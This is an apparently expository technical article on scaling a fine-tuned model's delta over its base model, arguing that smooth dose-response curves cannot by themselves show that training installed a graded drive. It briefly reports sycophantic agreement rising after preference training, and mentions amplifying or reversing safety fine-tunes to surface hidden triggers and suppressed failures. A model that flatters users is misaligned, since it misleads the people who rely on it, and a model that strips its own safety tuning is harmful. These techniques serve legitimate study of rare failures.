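# Scaling a language model's fine-tuning delta as a test for a separate, graded drive

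## Background: the fine-tuning delta and the claim to be tested

A language model generates text by assigning probabilities to possible continuations. Fine-tuning changes those probabilities by training the model further after its first general training. The fine-tuning delta is the difference between the model after fine-tuning and the model before it. Anyone who has both versions can multiply the delta by a number while generating text. Multiplying by one half weakens the effect of fine-tuning, and multiplying by two or ten exaggerates it. Researchers use this to compare training settings with little computation, to strengthen the effect of fine-tuning without more training, and to find rare faults.

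Scaling the delta is also relevant to what fine-tuning adds to a model. When a behaviour grows steadily with the multiplier, training may seem to have added a drive, something like an appetite, whose strength the multiplier sets. Judging whether the curves support that conclusion requires some technical background.

### From scores to probabilities

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be negative and have no fixed total, so the softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A routine called the decoder then draws a token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the computation starts again.

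*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, gives a toy example of a customer-service agent with four possible next tokens, each standing for an action. The tokens for looking up the order, escalating the case, asking for clarification and denying the request have logits of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The exponentials are about 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37, which sum to 19.13, so the probability of looking up the order is 12.18/19.13, or 0.637.

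Temperature is a number T that divides every logit before the softmax:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where zᵢ is the logit of token i. With the same four logits, Hydari and Iqbal get these probabilities:

| T | Look up order | Escalate | Ask for clarification | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

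Lowering the temperature T concentrates probability on the highest-scoring token, whose probability approaches 1 as T approaches zero. Raising T spreads probability more evenly. The four actions are in the same order in every row because dividing all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change their ranking.

*Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) equivalently defines temperature as raising each probability to the power 1/T and renormalising so that the results sum to one. A temperature of 0.5 therefore squares the probabilities before renormalising. Raising a distribution to a power above 1 is called sharpening. It shifts probability from unlikely outputs to likely ones without introducing a new preference.

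A token's log-probability equals its logit minus a constant that all tokens share at that step. The softmax cancels shared constants, so scaling a difference of logits gives the same distribution as scaling a difference of log-probabilities, and papers use the two interchangeably.

### What fine-tuning is

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Several kinds of fine-tuning can follow, often one after another. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a current and unusually open example from the Allen Institute for AI, whose flagship model went through three stages after pretraining.

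The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, uses demonstrations. Developers collect examples of good responses and train the model to make those responses more probable.

Preference training uses comparisons in which a person or another model picks the better of two responses to a prompt. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward model to these judgements and then train the language model to produce responses that score well. They usually add a penalty, weighted by a number β, for moving too far from the starting model. This distance is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' output distributions. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Olmo 3 uses, drops the separate reward model. *Value Drifts* (2025) gives DPO's reward for a response as β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the tuned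 model to its probability under the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That log-ratio is the fine-tuning delta, so DPO uses the delta as a reward.

The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. A checking function replaces the reward model and gives a reward when the model answers a mathematics problem correctly or when its response meets a constraint that a program can verify.

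"Base model" here means the model immediately before the fine-tuning under discussion, which may already have had a lot of fine-tuning. The Olmo team released the checkpoints from every stage, so a researcher can compute separate deltas for training on demonstrations, preference training and reinforcement learning. The team also trained RL-Zero variants by applying reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model, which is therefore their base model.

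A single training stage can change a model's behaviour noticeably. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tracked sycophantic agreement, the tendency to agree with a user whether or not the user is right, through the training stages of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The rate more than doubled after the DPO stage and stayed up through the reinforcement learning that followed. A change like this might lead people to say that training has added a drive.

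### The scaling rule

Write λ for the scaling coefficient, the number that multiplies the delta. For every candidate token,

log-probability at λ = base + λ × (tuned − base) − constant

where "base" and "tuned" are the log-probabilities that the two models give that token, and the constant makes the probabilities sum to one. At λ = 0 the rule gives the base model and at λ = 1 the tuned model. Values in between interpolate, values above 1 extrapolate past anything training produced, and negative values push the model in the direction opposite to its training.

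*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) derives the rule from the KL penalty, which also gives λ a meaning in terms of β. The paper writes the rule in an equivalent form, as a softmax over λ times the tuned logits plus (1 − λ) times the base logits. In practice, both models process the same text, the program combines their logits and draws one token, and both models then continue from the lengthened text. This takes twice the time and memory of ordinary generation.

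Suppose fine-tuning raised the toy agent's logit for asking for clarification from 1.0 to 2.0 and left the other three logits unchanged. The probability of asking is then 0.14 at λ = 0, 0.21 at λ = 0.5, 0.31 at λ = 1 and 0.55 at λ = 2. Between λ = 1 and λ = 2, asking becomes more likely than looking up the order, a change that adjusting the temperature could not produce.

In real models, changing λ changes whole answers. Liu and colleagues asked how to make a fake credit card, using two 7-billion-parameter Zephyr models. The base model was a checkpoint trained on demonstrations, and the tuned model had also been trained with DPO. At λ = 0, the answer gave instructions. At λ = 1/6, it disavowed criminal activity but still gave a general overview. At λ = 1, it advised against the idea and named the legal consequences. At λ = 10, it still prohibited the idea, but the words had begun to run together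 and the sentence was losing coherence.

*Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, a 2025 research update from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, uses the same rule but starts from the tuned model. It takes the logits after training and adds α times the change that training made to them. The aim is to see what the model would do if training had moved it in "the same direction, but larger". Since α is only the extra amount, λ = 1 + α. The method is now also called logit diff amplification.

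The size of the coefficient alone is not enough to compare one fine-tune with another. Goodfire used α = 0.3 for a model fine-tuned partly on bad medical advice, α = 1 for a model with a hidden trigger, and α = 20 for a model early in a reinforcement-learning run, when the two sets of logits were still close together. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) state formally that one unit of the coefficient is the step between two particular models, so λ = 2 stands for a different shift in logits with every fine-tune. They use the KL divergence from the base model to compare fine-tunes. Their α also runs in the opposite direction, from −1 at the tuned model to 0 at the base model, because they want to undo a safety fine-tune and see the failures it suppressed.

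A delta can also come from a prompt, without any training. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) borrows a technique from image generation. It runs a single model with and without the prompt, then scales the difference by a guidance strength γ. At γ = 0 the prompt has no influence, at γ = 1 the model behaves as it does under ordinary prompting, and above 1 the prompt has more influence than usual.

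Finally, the delta can be a difference between parameters, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. Call the base model's parameters θ₀ and the tuned model's θ₁. The counterpart of the rule is

θ(λ) = θ₀ + λ × (θ₁ − θ₀)

and the result is one new model that runs at the normal cost. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, write it as θ₁ + α(θ₁ − θ₀) and chose α between 0.1 and 0.5 for publicly released models, so their λ runs from 1.1 to 1.5. The weight-space rule agrees with the logit-space rule at λ = 0 and λ = 1. Elsewhere the two generally part, because a network's outputs are not a linear function of its parameters. Liu and colleagues tried combining weights as a cheaper substitute for combining logits and found it workable, at some loss of performance.

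The symbols convert as follows.

| Work | Symbol | Difference that it scales | Value at base | Value at tuned | λ equals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | λ | logits, tuned minus base | 0 | 1 | λ |
| Sanchez and colleagues | γ | log-probabilities, with prompt minus without | 0 (no prompt) | 1 (ordinary prompt) | γ |
| Zheng and colleagues | α | parameters, tuned minus base | −1 | 0 | 1 + α |
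| Goodfire | α | logits, tuned minus base | −1 | 0 | 1 + α |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | α | log-probabilities, base minus tuned | 0 | −1 | −α |

Zheng and colleagues also use γ, but for an interpolation coefficient between 0 and 1 that is unrelated to guidance strength. In their notation, λ = 1/γ.

### The argument and its rivals

Scaling the fine-tuning delta can make it seem like a separate part of the model. In *TuCo*, Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025) come close to describing it this way. A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, passes an internal state through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to that state. At every layer, they compute what the pretrained layer would have added, which they call the pretraining component. They call the rest of the tuned layer's output the fine-tuning component. They motivate this split with an idealised case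 in which fine-tuning builds new circuits alongside the old ones, but the split is exact for any fine-tuned model, with or without such circuits. When they scaled up the fine-tuning component by 25% in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the model's agreement with Christian beliefs rose by 24%.

Suppose somebody did the same with the preference-training delta of Olmo 3 and found that sycophantic agreement climbed steadily with λ. It would be natural to say that the training had given the model a drive to agree with people, and that λ was turning it up. Spelled out, the reasoning runs:

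1. Changing λ changes only what fine-tuning added.
2. Behaviour varies smoothly with λ.
3. A component that one can vary alone, with graded effects on behaviour, is a separate drive.

So fine-tuning installed a graded drive.

The first premise is about the model's internal workings: one can change the delta without changing how the other components work. The second is about measurement, and the evidence for it is a dose-response curve, which plots behaviour against λ. The third is about what a drive is. A graded drive here is a motivational state that varies in strength, competes with other motives, and favours some end across different situations and by different means. The conclusion follows if all three premises hold, so anyone who doubts it should say which premise fails.

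The main alternative explanation is that scaling merely sharpens the base model's own preferences. Suppose a base model choosing between two answers sides with the user 60% of the time, and fine-tuning only squares the probabilities. The tuned model then agrees 69% of the time, and doubling the delta raises this to 77%. Agreement rises smoothly with λ even though fine-tuning added no new preference for agreement.

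A third possibility is that fine-tuning added a preference, but the preference is not a drive. Suppose the base model agrees 40% of the time and the tuned model 60%. Sharpening cannot turn a minority answer into a majority one, so the delta here contains a residual tilt, a part that the base model's own log-probabilities do not predict. At λ = 2, this model also reaches 77%. But the tilt might be only a habit of opening replies with "You're right", after which agreement tends to follow. This habit would raise the measured rate in conversations that leave room for the phrase, even if the model had no tendency to bring about agreement by other means. A real delta could also combine sharpening and tilt in proportions that vary from prompt to prompt.

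## What scaling does to the output probabilities, and why the curve is smooth by construction

The second premise of the argument is that behaviour varies smoothly with λ. The algebra of the scaling rule produces smooth curves from almost any delta, including one that consists of random numbers, so we can expect a smooth curve before scaling the delta and measuring the behaviour.

For a fixed prompt and a complete answer y, the rule in terms of probabilities is

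π_λ(y) = base(y)^(1−λ) × tuned(y)^λ / Z(λ)

where Z(λ) is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, so that the probabilities sum to one. If D(y) stands for the delta, log tuned(y) − log base(y), the same family has a second form:

π_λ(y) = base(y) × exp(λD(y)) / Z(λ)

Statisticians call this a geometric path between two distributions. They use such paths in thermodynamic integration, which physicists developed to calculate the difference in free energy between two molecular systems (Masrani, Le and Wood, *The Thermodynamic Variational Objective*, 2019).

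A path of this kind exists between almost any two distributions. Brekelmans, Masrani and colleagues (2020) stress in *All in the Exponential Family* that they assume nothing about the form of the two endpoint distributions. The two must have the same support, meaning neither gives zero probability to an answer that the other allows. A softmax never outputs exactly zero, so two models with a common vocabulary meet this condition unless the decoder deletes tokens first.

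When λ is between 0 and 1, π_λ is a compromise between the two models because, of all possible distributions, it has the smallest weighted sum of KL divergences from them, with weight 1 − λ on the base model and λ on the tuned model. A second property, which also covers extrapolation, is that π_λ is the closest to the base model among all distributions with the same average delta. *Likelihood Ratio Exponential Families* (Brekelmans, Nielsen and colleagues, 2020) sets out both properties.

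### Scaling as retraining with a different penalty

KL-regularised fine-tuning looks for the distribution π that maximises

average reward under π − β × KL(π ‖ base)

Suppose training could reach any distribution at all. With r(y) for the reward, define

π*(y) = base(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z again makes the probabilities sum to one. Collecting terms turns the objective into β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide, so π* is the best solution.

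If the tuned model equals π*, its delta is D(y) = r(y)/β − log Z. The log Z term is the same for every answer, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalized. Scaling the delta by λ replaces r/β with λr/β, which equals r/(β/λ). Liu and colleagues prove that this gives exactly the model that training with a penalty of strength β/λ would have given. If the original β was 0.1, λ = 2 corresponds to training at 0.05 and λ = 0.5 to training at 0.2. As λ approaches zero, the penalty grows to infinity and the model approaches the base model. A negative λ gives the optimum for the same reward with its sign reversed.

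The theorem assumes that the tuned model reached the optimum. Real training searches over a network's parameters, uses a limited sample of prompts and stops after a set number of steps. A real model's delta is therefore r/β plus some error, and λ multiplies both, so an error that was harmless in the tuned model is ten times as large in log-probability at λ = 10.

A tuned model's fit to the formula is also no evidence that the network contains anything like a goal. For any two distributions with the same support, one can define r(y) as β × D(y), which makes the tuned model the exact optimum for that "reward". A model trained to imitate recipes, with no reward in its training, fits the formula as well as a model that learned from human preferences.

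Liu and colleagues extend the derivation to weighted sums of several rewards, so a single coefficient doesn't imply a single preference. If the training reward added a score for politeness to a score for accuracy, the delta contains both, and λ scales them together.

### From whole answers to single tokens

A model's probability for an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so the rule can be applied either to whole answers or to one token at a time, but the two versions normalise differently. The exact family applies it to whole answers and uses one normalising constant, Z(λ), for all of them. No decoder can compute this constant, because it is a sum over every possible answer. The practical method applies the rule only to the next token and makes the probabilities sum to one at every step. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025)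 calls the corresponding versions of a related construction the global and local product of experts.

Multiplying the practical method's token probabilities together gives the right numerator but the wrong denominator. The denominator is the product of the normalizing constants from each step, which depend on the tokens that came before. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves, for a single model at a low temperature, that the practical and exact methods agree only when this product is the same for every answer. The same algebra applies to two models.

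Suppose both models open a reply with "Sure" half the time and with "Well" half the time. After "Well" the models are identical. After "Sure", the base model agrees with the user in 50% of replies and the tuned model in 90%. At λ = 2, the per-token rule still gives "Sure" a probability of 50%, because the two models have the same probabilities for the opening. The exact family gives it 62%, because it weights each opening by the sum of tuned²/base over everything that can follow. That sum is 0.9²/0.5 + 0.1²/0.5 = 1.64 after "Sure" and 1 after "Well", so the probability of "Sure" is 1.64/2.64 ≈ 0.62.

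In general, the exact rule multiplies each candidate token's weight by a factor that depends on the text still to come. The factor is 1 if the two models assign the same probabilities to everything after that token. If the probabilities differ, the factor is below 1 for λ between 0 and 1 and above 1 for λ greater than 1. Extrapolating with the exact rule therefore favours openings after which fine-tuning made a large difference, whereas the per-token rule omits this factor. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) derives the corresponding factor for a single model, which reflects the expected likelihood of the completions after each token.

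It is less clear how much the difference matters in practice. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) reports an experiment with a product of several next-token distributions, in which a compute-intensive correction towards the exact version mostly changed the surface form of the answers. But that product had only positive exponents, whereas the base model's exponent is negative above λ = 1, which makes the step constants more sensitive to disagreement between the models. Liu and colleagues found that, on one measure, scaled and retrained models differed more as λ grew, and they describe the per-token rule as a poor approximation above 1.

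The curve remains smooth despite the approximation. Each token's probability is a smooth function of λ, and an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The rate of any behaviour is the sum of the probabilities of the answers that show it. If answers have a maximum length, this sum has finitely many terms, so the rate is also smooth in λ.

### Why two competing tokens follow an S-curve

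In a fixed context, comparing two tokens removes the normalising constant altogether. The log-odds of token A against token B, which is the log of the ratio of their probabilities, is

log-odds at λ = base log-odds + λ × (delta of A − delta of B)

The log-odds of A over B are a straight line in λ. When the choice is between A and B, the probability of A is 1/(1 + exp(−log-odds)), so it follows an S-curve in λ.

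For example, one token might begin an agreeing reply and another a disagreeing one. The base model's log-odds for the agreeing token are −4, and fine-tuning adds 2.5.

| λ | Log-odds | Probability of agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 1.8% |
| 1 | −1.5 | 18% |
| 2 | 1 | 73% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 97% |

Each step in λ adds the same 2.5 to the log-odds. In the last column, the tendency is nearly absent in the base model, occasional in the tuned model and dominant once amplified, which someone who saw only that column might mistake for a drive overcoming some resistance between λ = 1 and λ = 2. The curve is steepest at λ = 1.6, where the log-odds cross zero, and that point depends on the base model as much as on the delta. On a prompt where the base log-odds were −1, the same delta would put the crossing at λ = 0.4.

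Sharpening and a residual tilt both produce this S-curve, so we cannot use its shape to tell the two explanations apart. In the earlier examples, each unit of λ added 0.41 to the log-odds of agreement under sharpening and 0.81 with a tilt.

### Two identities that hold for any delta

A more general result covers any score f that one can assign to a whole answer, such as 1 for agreeing with the user and 0 for disagreeing. Write E_λ for the average over answers from π_λ. The log-probability of an answer is

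log π_λ(y) = log base(y) + λD(y) − log Z(λ)

Its derivative with respect to λ is D(y) minus the derivative of log Z(λ). Since Z(λ) is the sum of base(y) × exp(λD(y)), the derivative of its logarithm is the sum of D(y) × π_λ(y), which is the average delta, E_λ[D]. It follows that

dπ_λ(y)/dλ = π_λ(y) × (D(y) − E_λ[D])

An answer gains probability while its delta is above the current average and loses probability once the average has passed it. Multiplying both sides by f(y) and adding up over all answers gives the first identity:

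dE_λ[f]/dλ = E_λ[fD] − E_λ[f] × E_λ[D] = Cov_λ(f, D)

The average score changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the delta. If f is the delta itself, the covariance becomes a variance:

dE_λ[D]/dλ = Var_λ(D) ≥ 0

The average delta never falls as λ rises, and it stays level only when the two models are identical. Masrani and colleagues use a more general version of the first identity to estimate gradients in training, and Brekelmans and colleagues derive the second in *All in the Exponential Family*. By definition, the average delta is −KL(base ‖ tuned) at λ = 0 and KL(tuned ‖ base) at λ = 1, so it rises from a negative number to a positive one whenever the models differ.

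The proof holds for any D, whatever its source. If we add a random number to each of a base model's logits in some context and treat the result as the tuned model, the average noise still rises with λ, every pair of tokens with different noise values still follows an S-curve, and every score still changes smoothly. If the random numbers have variance 1 and the base model spreads its probability over many tokens, the average noise starts near zero and at first rises by about 1 per unit of λ. A random delta is a useful control because it produces these smooth curves too.

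Masrani and colleagues plotted the same quantity for a small system that generates images of handwritten digits, with two of its probability distributions at the ends of the path. The average log ratio often rose sharply until a mixing weight of about 0.3, then stayed almost flat up to 1. Plotted as a dose-response curve, this would look like a saturating response, although nobody would attribute a drive to the digit generator.

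When a decoder generates text token by token, the second identity applies to each step but not to the whole answer. In a fixed context, the average delta of the next token rises with λ, but the average total over an answer can still fall. Suppose fine-tuning raised the probability of opening A from 50% to 60%, at the expense of opening B. The two models agree on everything after A, but after B, fine-tuning raised one of two continuations from 10% to 90%. Under the per-token rule, the average total delta is 0.72 at λ = 1 and only 0.21 at λ = 10, because at λ = 10 the decoder nearly always chooses A and so rarely reaches the text where the models differ most. The exact family would have moved towards B. The average total delta could therefore fall in a real experiment, but the decoding method would be the cause, and the curve would still be smooth.

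### What remains for an experiment to find out

The second premise is true of almost every delta, so it can't be evidence for a graded drive over the alternatives. Other features of the curve can be informative.

The mathematics of the family does not determine whether a behaviour measured independently of the delta will rise or fall with λ. The covariance in the first identity can be positive or negative, and it can change sign as λ changes, because the distribution it is computed over changes too. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, applied the scaling rule to two models after preference training. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, rose at every step from λ = 0 to λ = 2 in both. Scores on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K rose from 57.0 to 60.7 and then fell to 54.7 in Llama 3.1 8B, and fell all the way from 82.2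 to 65.5 in Qwen2.5 7B. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, trained small models to match scaled distributions. Answers kept getting shorter up to λ = 10, while accuracy on one set of competition problems peaked at λ = 1.5.

In the exact family, an answer gains probability only until the average delta overtakes its own. The average never decreases as the scale increases, so each answer's probability has at most one peak. The same holds for any single token in a fixed context. A curve that rises and then falls therefore does not show two motives in competition, since it can peak just because another answer or token has a larger delta.

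The shape of the curve also depends on the decoding method. Zhu, Zhang and Wang had their models always pick the most probable token, so the answer to a single question stays the same over a range of λ and then switches. The curve for the whole benchmark is gradual only because different questions switch at different values of λ. It therefore reflects the mixture of questions and doesn't show that one tendency inside the model is gradually strengthening.

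The other informative feature is whether the delta pushes in the same direction across contexts. On a single prompt, the log-odds between two tokens are linear in λ, so the preference between them is monotone, but the slope may have the opposite sign on another prompt. Suppose the log-odds of agreeing with the user are −1 + 3λ on one prompt and 3 − λ on another. The average rate of agreement is 61% at λ = 0, 88% at λ = 1, 75% at λ = 3 and 56% at λ = 5. The average rises between 0 and 1 even though the delta promotes agreement on one prompt and suppresses it on the other. The third premise needs a graded drive that favours the same end in different situations. The slopes on separate prompts are evidence about whether the delta does this, and averaging over prompts can hide them.

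### Why very large coefficients produce nonsense

As λ grows, the token with the largest delta approaches probability 1 in its context, however unlikely it was initially. The delta is the log of a ratio of two probabilities, and that ratio can be large even when both are tiny. Suppose a context allows four tokens: "you", "here", "never" and a word fragment. Fine-tuning makes "never" five times as likely and the fragment twenty times as likely, but the fragment's probability is still only 0.002%.

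| λ | "you" | "here" | "never" | Fragment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 38% | 2% | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.002% |
| 2 | 57% | 7% | 35% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 2% | under 0.1% | 93% | 5% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 2% | 98% |

At λ = 5 the scaled model exaggerates what fine-tuning taught. At λ = 10 it almost always produces a token to which both models give a very low probability. Nearly all of the hundred thousand tokens in a real vocabulary are improbable in any given context, so there are many chances for one of them to have the highest ratio. Training also does little to make these ratios accurate, because tokens that almost never occur contribute almost nothing to the average loss.

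The damage then accumulates, because once a fragment is in the text, both models have to continue from it. Neither was trained on much text of that kind, so the deltas at the next step are even less meaningful. When Liu and colleagues used λ = 5 in a task of rewriting arguments as prose, the model copied the arguments word for word with fragments such as "text20" between them. The rule's effect on the tails of the two distributions explains this kind of breakdown without an overexcited drive.

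The usual remedy is a plausibility threshold. Before scaling, the decoder discards every token whose probability under a reference model, often the tuned one, is below some fraction of the most probable token's. With a fraction of one tenth and the tuned model as reference, the cut-off in the example is 7%, which removes the fragment and keeps the three words. At λ = 10, "never" then has over 99.9% of the probability. The threshold excludes implausible tokens but does not limit the exaggeration, so the output may be no more useful than text full of fragments if every other sentence begins with "never".

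Because the threshold removes improbable tokens, the scaled model no longer matches the tuned model exactly at λ = 1. A behaviour that has to start with a token below the cut-off cannot appear at any λ, which is a serious drawback when searching for rare faults, as Goodfire does. If the cut-off depends only on the tuned model, the same tokens survive in a given context at every λ, and their relative probabilities follow the same S-curves as before. If it depends on the scaled distribution, tokens drop out or return as λ changes, and the curve can jump at those points.

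## How a scaled delta can imitate a lower temperature, and how to tell the two apart

Scaling almost any delta gives a smooth curve, so we can't tell from the smoothness what the delta contains. With one kind of delta, the base model could produce the same curve on its own at a lower temperature, which would defeat the argument for a drive.

Call a delta pure sharpening if, in a given context, it equals the base model's log-probabilities multiplied by a positive number c, plus a constant:

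D = c × log base + constant

Normalising removes the constant, and the scaling rule becomes

π_λ ∝ base^(1 + λc)

where ∝ means "proportional to". This is the base model at temperature T = 1/(1 + λc). If c = 1, coefficients of 1, 2 and 10 correspond to temperatures of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/11. In the earlier example of a model that sided with the user 60% of the time, the rates of 69% at λ = 1 and 77% at λ = 2 are what the base model gives at the first two of these temperatures. Someone who had never seen the tuned model could draw the whole dose-response curve by turning T down, and nobody supposes that turning T down gives a model a new motive.

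Training on a reward can produce this kind of delta. In *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, Tomihari and Sato (2026) study KL-regularised fine-tuning where the reward is the base model's own log-probability for an answer. The optimal solution is the base distribution raised to the power 1 + 1/β, so c = 1/β. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) describes the same reward without a KL penalty, in which case the optimal solution puts all its probability on the most likely answers. In both cases the reward comes entirely from the base model, so training on a reward is not enough to show that the delta contains a new preference.

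### Splitting a delta into sharpening and tilt

A real delta will rarely fit the formula exactly. Write R for the part that the base log-probabilities do not predict, which is the residual tilt:

D = c × log base + R + constant

π_λ ∝ base^(1 + λc) × exp(λR)

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) calls a distribution of this form "tempered and tilted". Such a distribution is the best solution when the training objective combines an ordinary reward with a multiple of the base model's log-likelihood. A reward model that scores fluent text highly might have a similar effect without anyone intending it, since fluent text also tends to be likely.

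*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* uses one parameter for the temperature and another for the strength of the tilt. *CarBoN* (2025) also fits a temperature and a separate shift in the logits for each input, which together make high-scoring sample answers more probable without changing the base model's parameters. Scaling a delta changes both the effective temperature and the tilt through a single coefficient, λ, so either change could explain why a behaviour grows with λ.

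### Two deltas with the same entropy

A common way to check for sharpening is to measure entropy, the average of −log probability. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Lower temperatures reduce entropy, but entropy can also fall without sharpening, as a small example shows.

Suppose a base model chooses among three tokens, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. One fine-tune squares these probabilities and renormalises them, which is pure sharpening with c = 1. Another adds log 3 to B's score and leaves the other scores unchanged, which triples B's weight relative to A and C.

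| Delta | λ | A | B | C | Entropy (nats) | Odds of A to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 6 to 1 |
| Sharpening | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.74 | 15 to 1 |
| Sharpening | 1 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 36 to 1 |
| Sharpening | 2 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.004 | 0.37 | 216 to 1 |
| Tilt towards B | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 6 to 1 |
| Tilt towards B | 1 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.86 | 6 to 1 |
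| Tilt towards B | 2 | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 6 to 1 |

The sharpened model at λ = 1 and the tilted model at λ = 2 both have an entropy of about 0.59 nats, so measuring entropy alone would not distinguish them. Their choices differ, since one picks A nearly four times in five and the other picks B about as often.

### What a temperature cannot do

The table contains four better tests. The simplest is to check whether the tokens change order. Sharpening keeps A ahead of B and B ahead of C at every positive λ, whereas the tilt puts B ahead of A once 3^λ exceeds 2, at λ ≈ 0.63. *Speak vs. Know* (2026), which tries temperature scaling on models' probabilities for survey answers, likewise notes that the transformation is strictly monotonic and so cannot change the most likely answer.

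If the delta were pure sharpening in every context, a decoder that always picks the most probable token would therefore write the same text at every λ. Zhu, Zhang and Wang decoded this way, and their models' benchmark scores changed with λ, so their deltas were not pure sharpening of the next-token probabilities.

Token rankings also distinguish models whose entropies match. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning methods on 280,908 held-out token positions. Multiplying an ordinarily trained model's logits by 1.081, equivalent to a temperature of 0.925, lowers its average entropy to that of a model trained with the paper's own method. Its inversion rate stays at 0.154, compared with 0.056 for the other model, because rescaling the logits cannot undo changes in rank.

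Token order doesn't always distinguish the two explanations. An unchanged order is compatible with either, because a tilt towards the leading token doesn't change the order. A reversal can also occur without a tilt. If fine-tuning flattened the base distribution, c is negative, and a large enough λ makes the exponent 1 + λc negative. With c = −0.5, all tokens are equally likely at λ = 2, and at λ = 4 the token that was least likely under the base model is the most likely. A reversal without a tilt can only happen when the tuned model's distribution is flatter than the base model's, which is easy to check at λ = 1.

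The odds between the remaining options are a finer test. A tilt changes the odds between two tokens only if R differs between them. Tripling B's weight lowers the probabilities of A and C by the same factor, so A stays six times as likely as C. A lower temperature raises all odds to the same power, so at λ = 1 the odds of A to C rise from 6:1 to 36:1.

In theory, a particular kind of training produces this pattern. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), which examines how far models follow hints about the answer to a question, considers training with a fixed reward R for picking the hinted option and a KL penalty of weight β. (R here is not the residual tilt.) At the optimum, the log-odds of the hinted option rise by R/β, and the proportions among the other options do not change. Tripling B's weight corresponds to R/β ≈ 1.1.

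The prediction is about the base and tuned models on the same hinted prompt. The difference between the tuned model's answers with and without the hint is a separate quantity, which *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* splits into the base model's response to the hint, plus the change that training made on the hinted prompt, minus the change it made on the prompt without the hint. So a tuned model could follow hints strongly even if fine-tuning contributed little to that habit.

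The odds test can also separate the two effects when a delta contains both. Suppose fine-tuning squares the probabilities and triples B's weight, which gives 0.56, 0.42 and 0.02 at λ = 1. The odds of A to C are 36 to 1 before rounding, the square of the base model's 6 to 1, so the exponent on the base model is 2. Squaring alone would have left B with a quarter of A's probability, but B has three quarters, so the tilt tripled it. The calculation needs two options that the training gave no reason to treat differently, here A and C, and the experimenter has to choose them before looking at the results.

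Entropy is informative when it rises. From the covariance identity, the entropy of the next token changes with λ at the rate

−Cov_λ(log π_λ, D)

Under pure sharpening, both terms in the covariance are positive multiples of log base, apart from constants. Their covariance is therefore a positive multiple of the variance of log base, so the entropy falls, or stays level if the base model gives all its options equal probability. Under a tilt, the entropy rises as long as the delta mostly favours tokens that are currently unlikely. In the example, it rises from 0.90 to a peak of 0.92 near λ = 0.4, while B is catching up with A, and then falls. A rise in entropy therefore rules out pure sharpening, but a fall is consistent with either explanation.

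Lowering the temperature cannot raise the entropy of the next token in a fixed context, but it can raise the entropy of whole answers when the decoder applies the temperature one token at a time. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) shows this with two binary tokens. At temperature 1, the first token is split 51% to 49%. If it takes the likelier value, the second token is also split 51% to 49%, and otherwise the second token is 99% certain. Lowering the temperature from 1/2 to 1/10 makes the likelier first value more common, so more answers have an uncertain second token, and the entropy of the two tokens together rises from about 1.05 to 1.08 nats. An increase in the variety of complete answers is therefore weaker evidence against sharpening than an increase in next-token entropy.

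The last test is to make the coefficient very large. Nearly all the probability then goes to the token with the largest D, and so the highest tuned-to-base ratio. If D is a positive multiple of log base, that token is A, the base model's most likely token, whereas under the tilt it is B. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) proves the corresponding result for reinforcement learning from human feedback under an idealised reward model. As the weight of the KL penalty falls to zero, which is equivalent to raising λ, the model concentrates on the completions with the highest acceptability.

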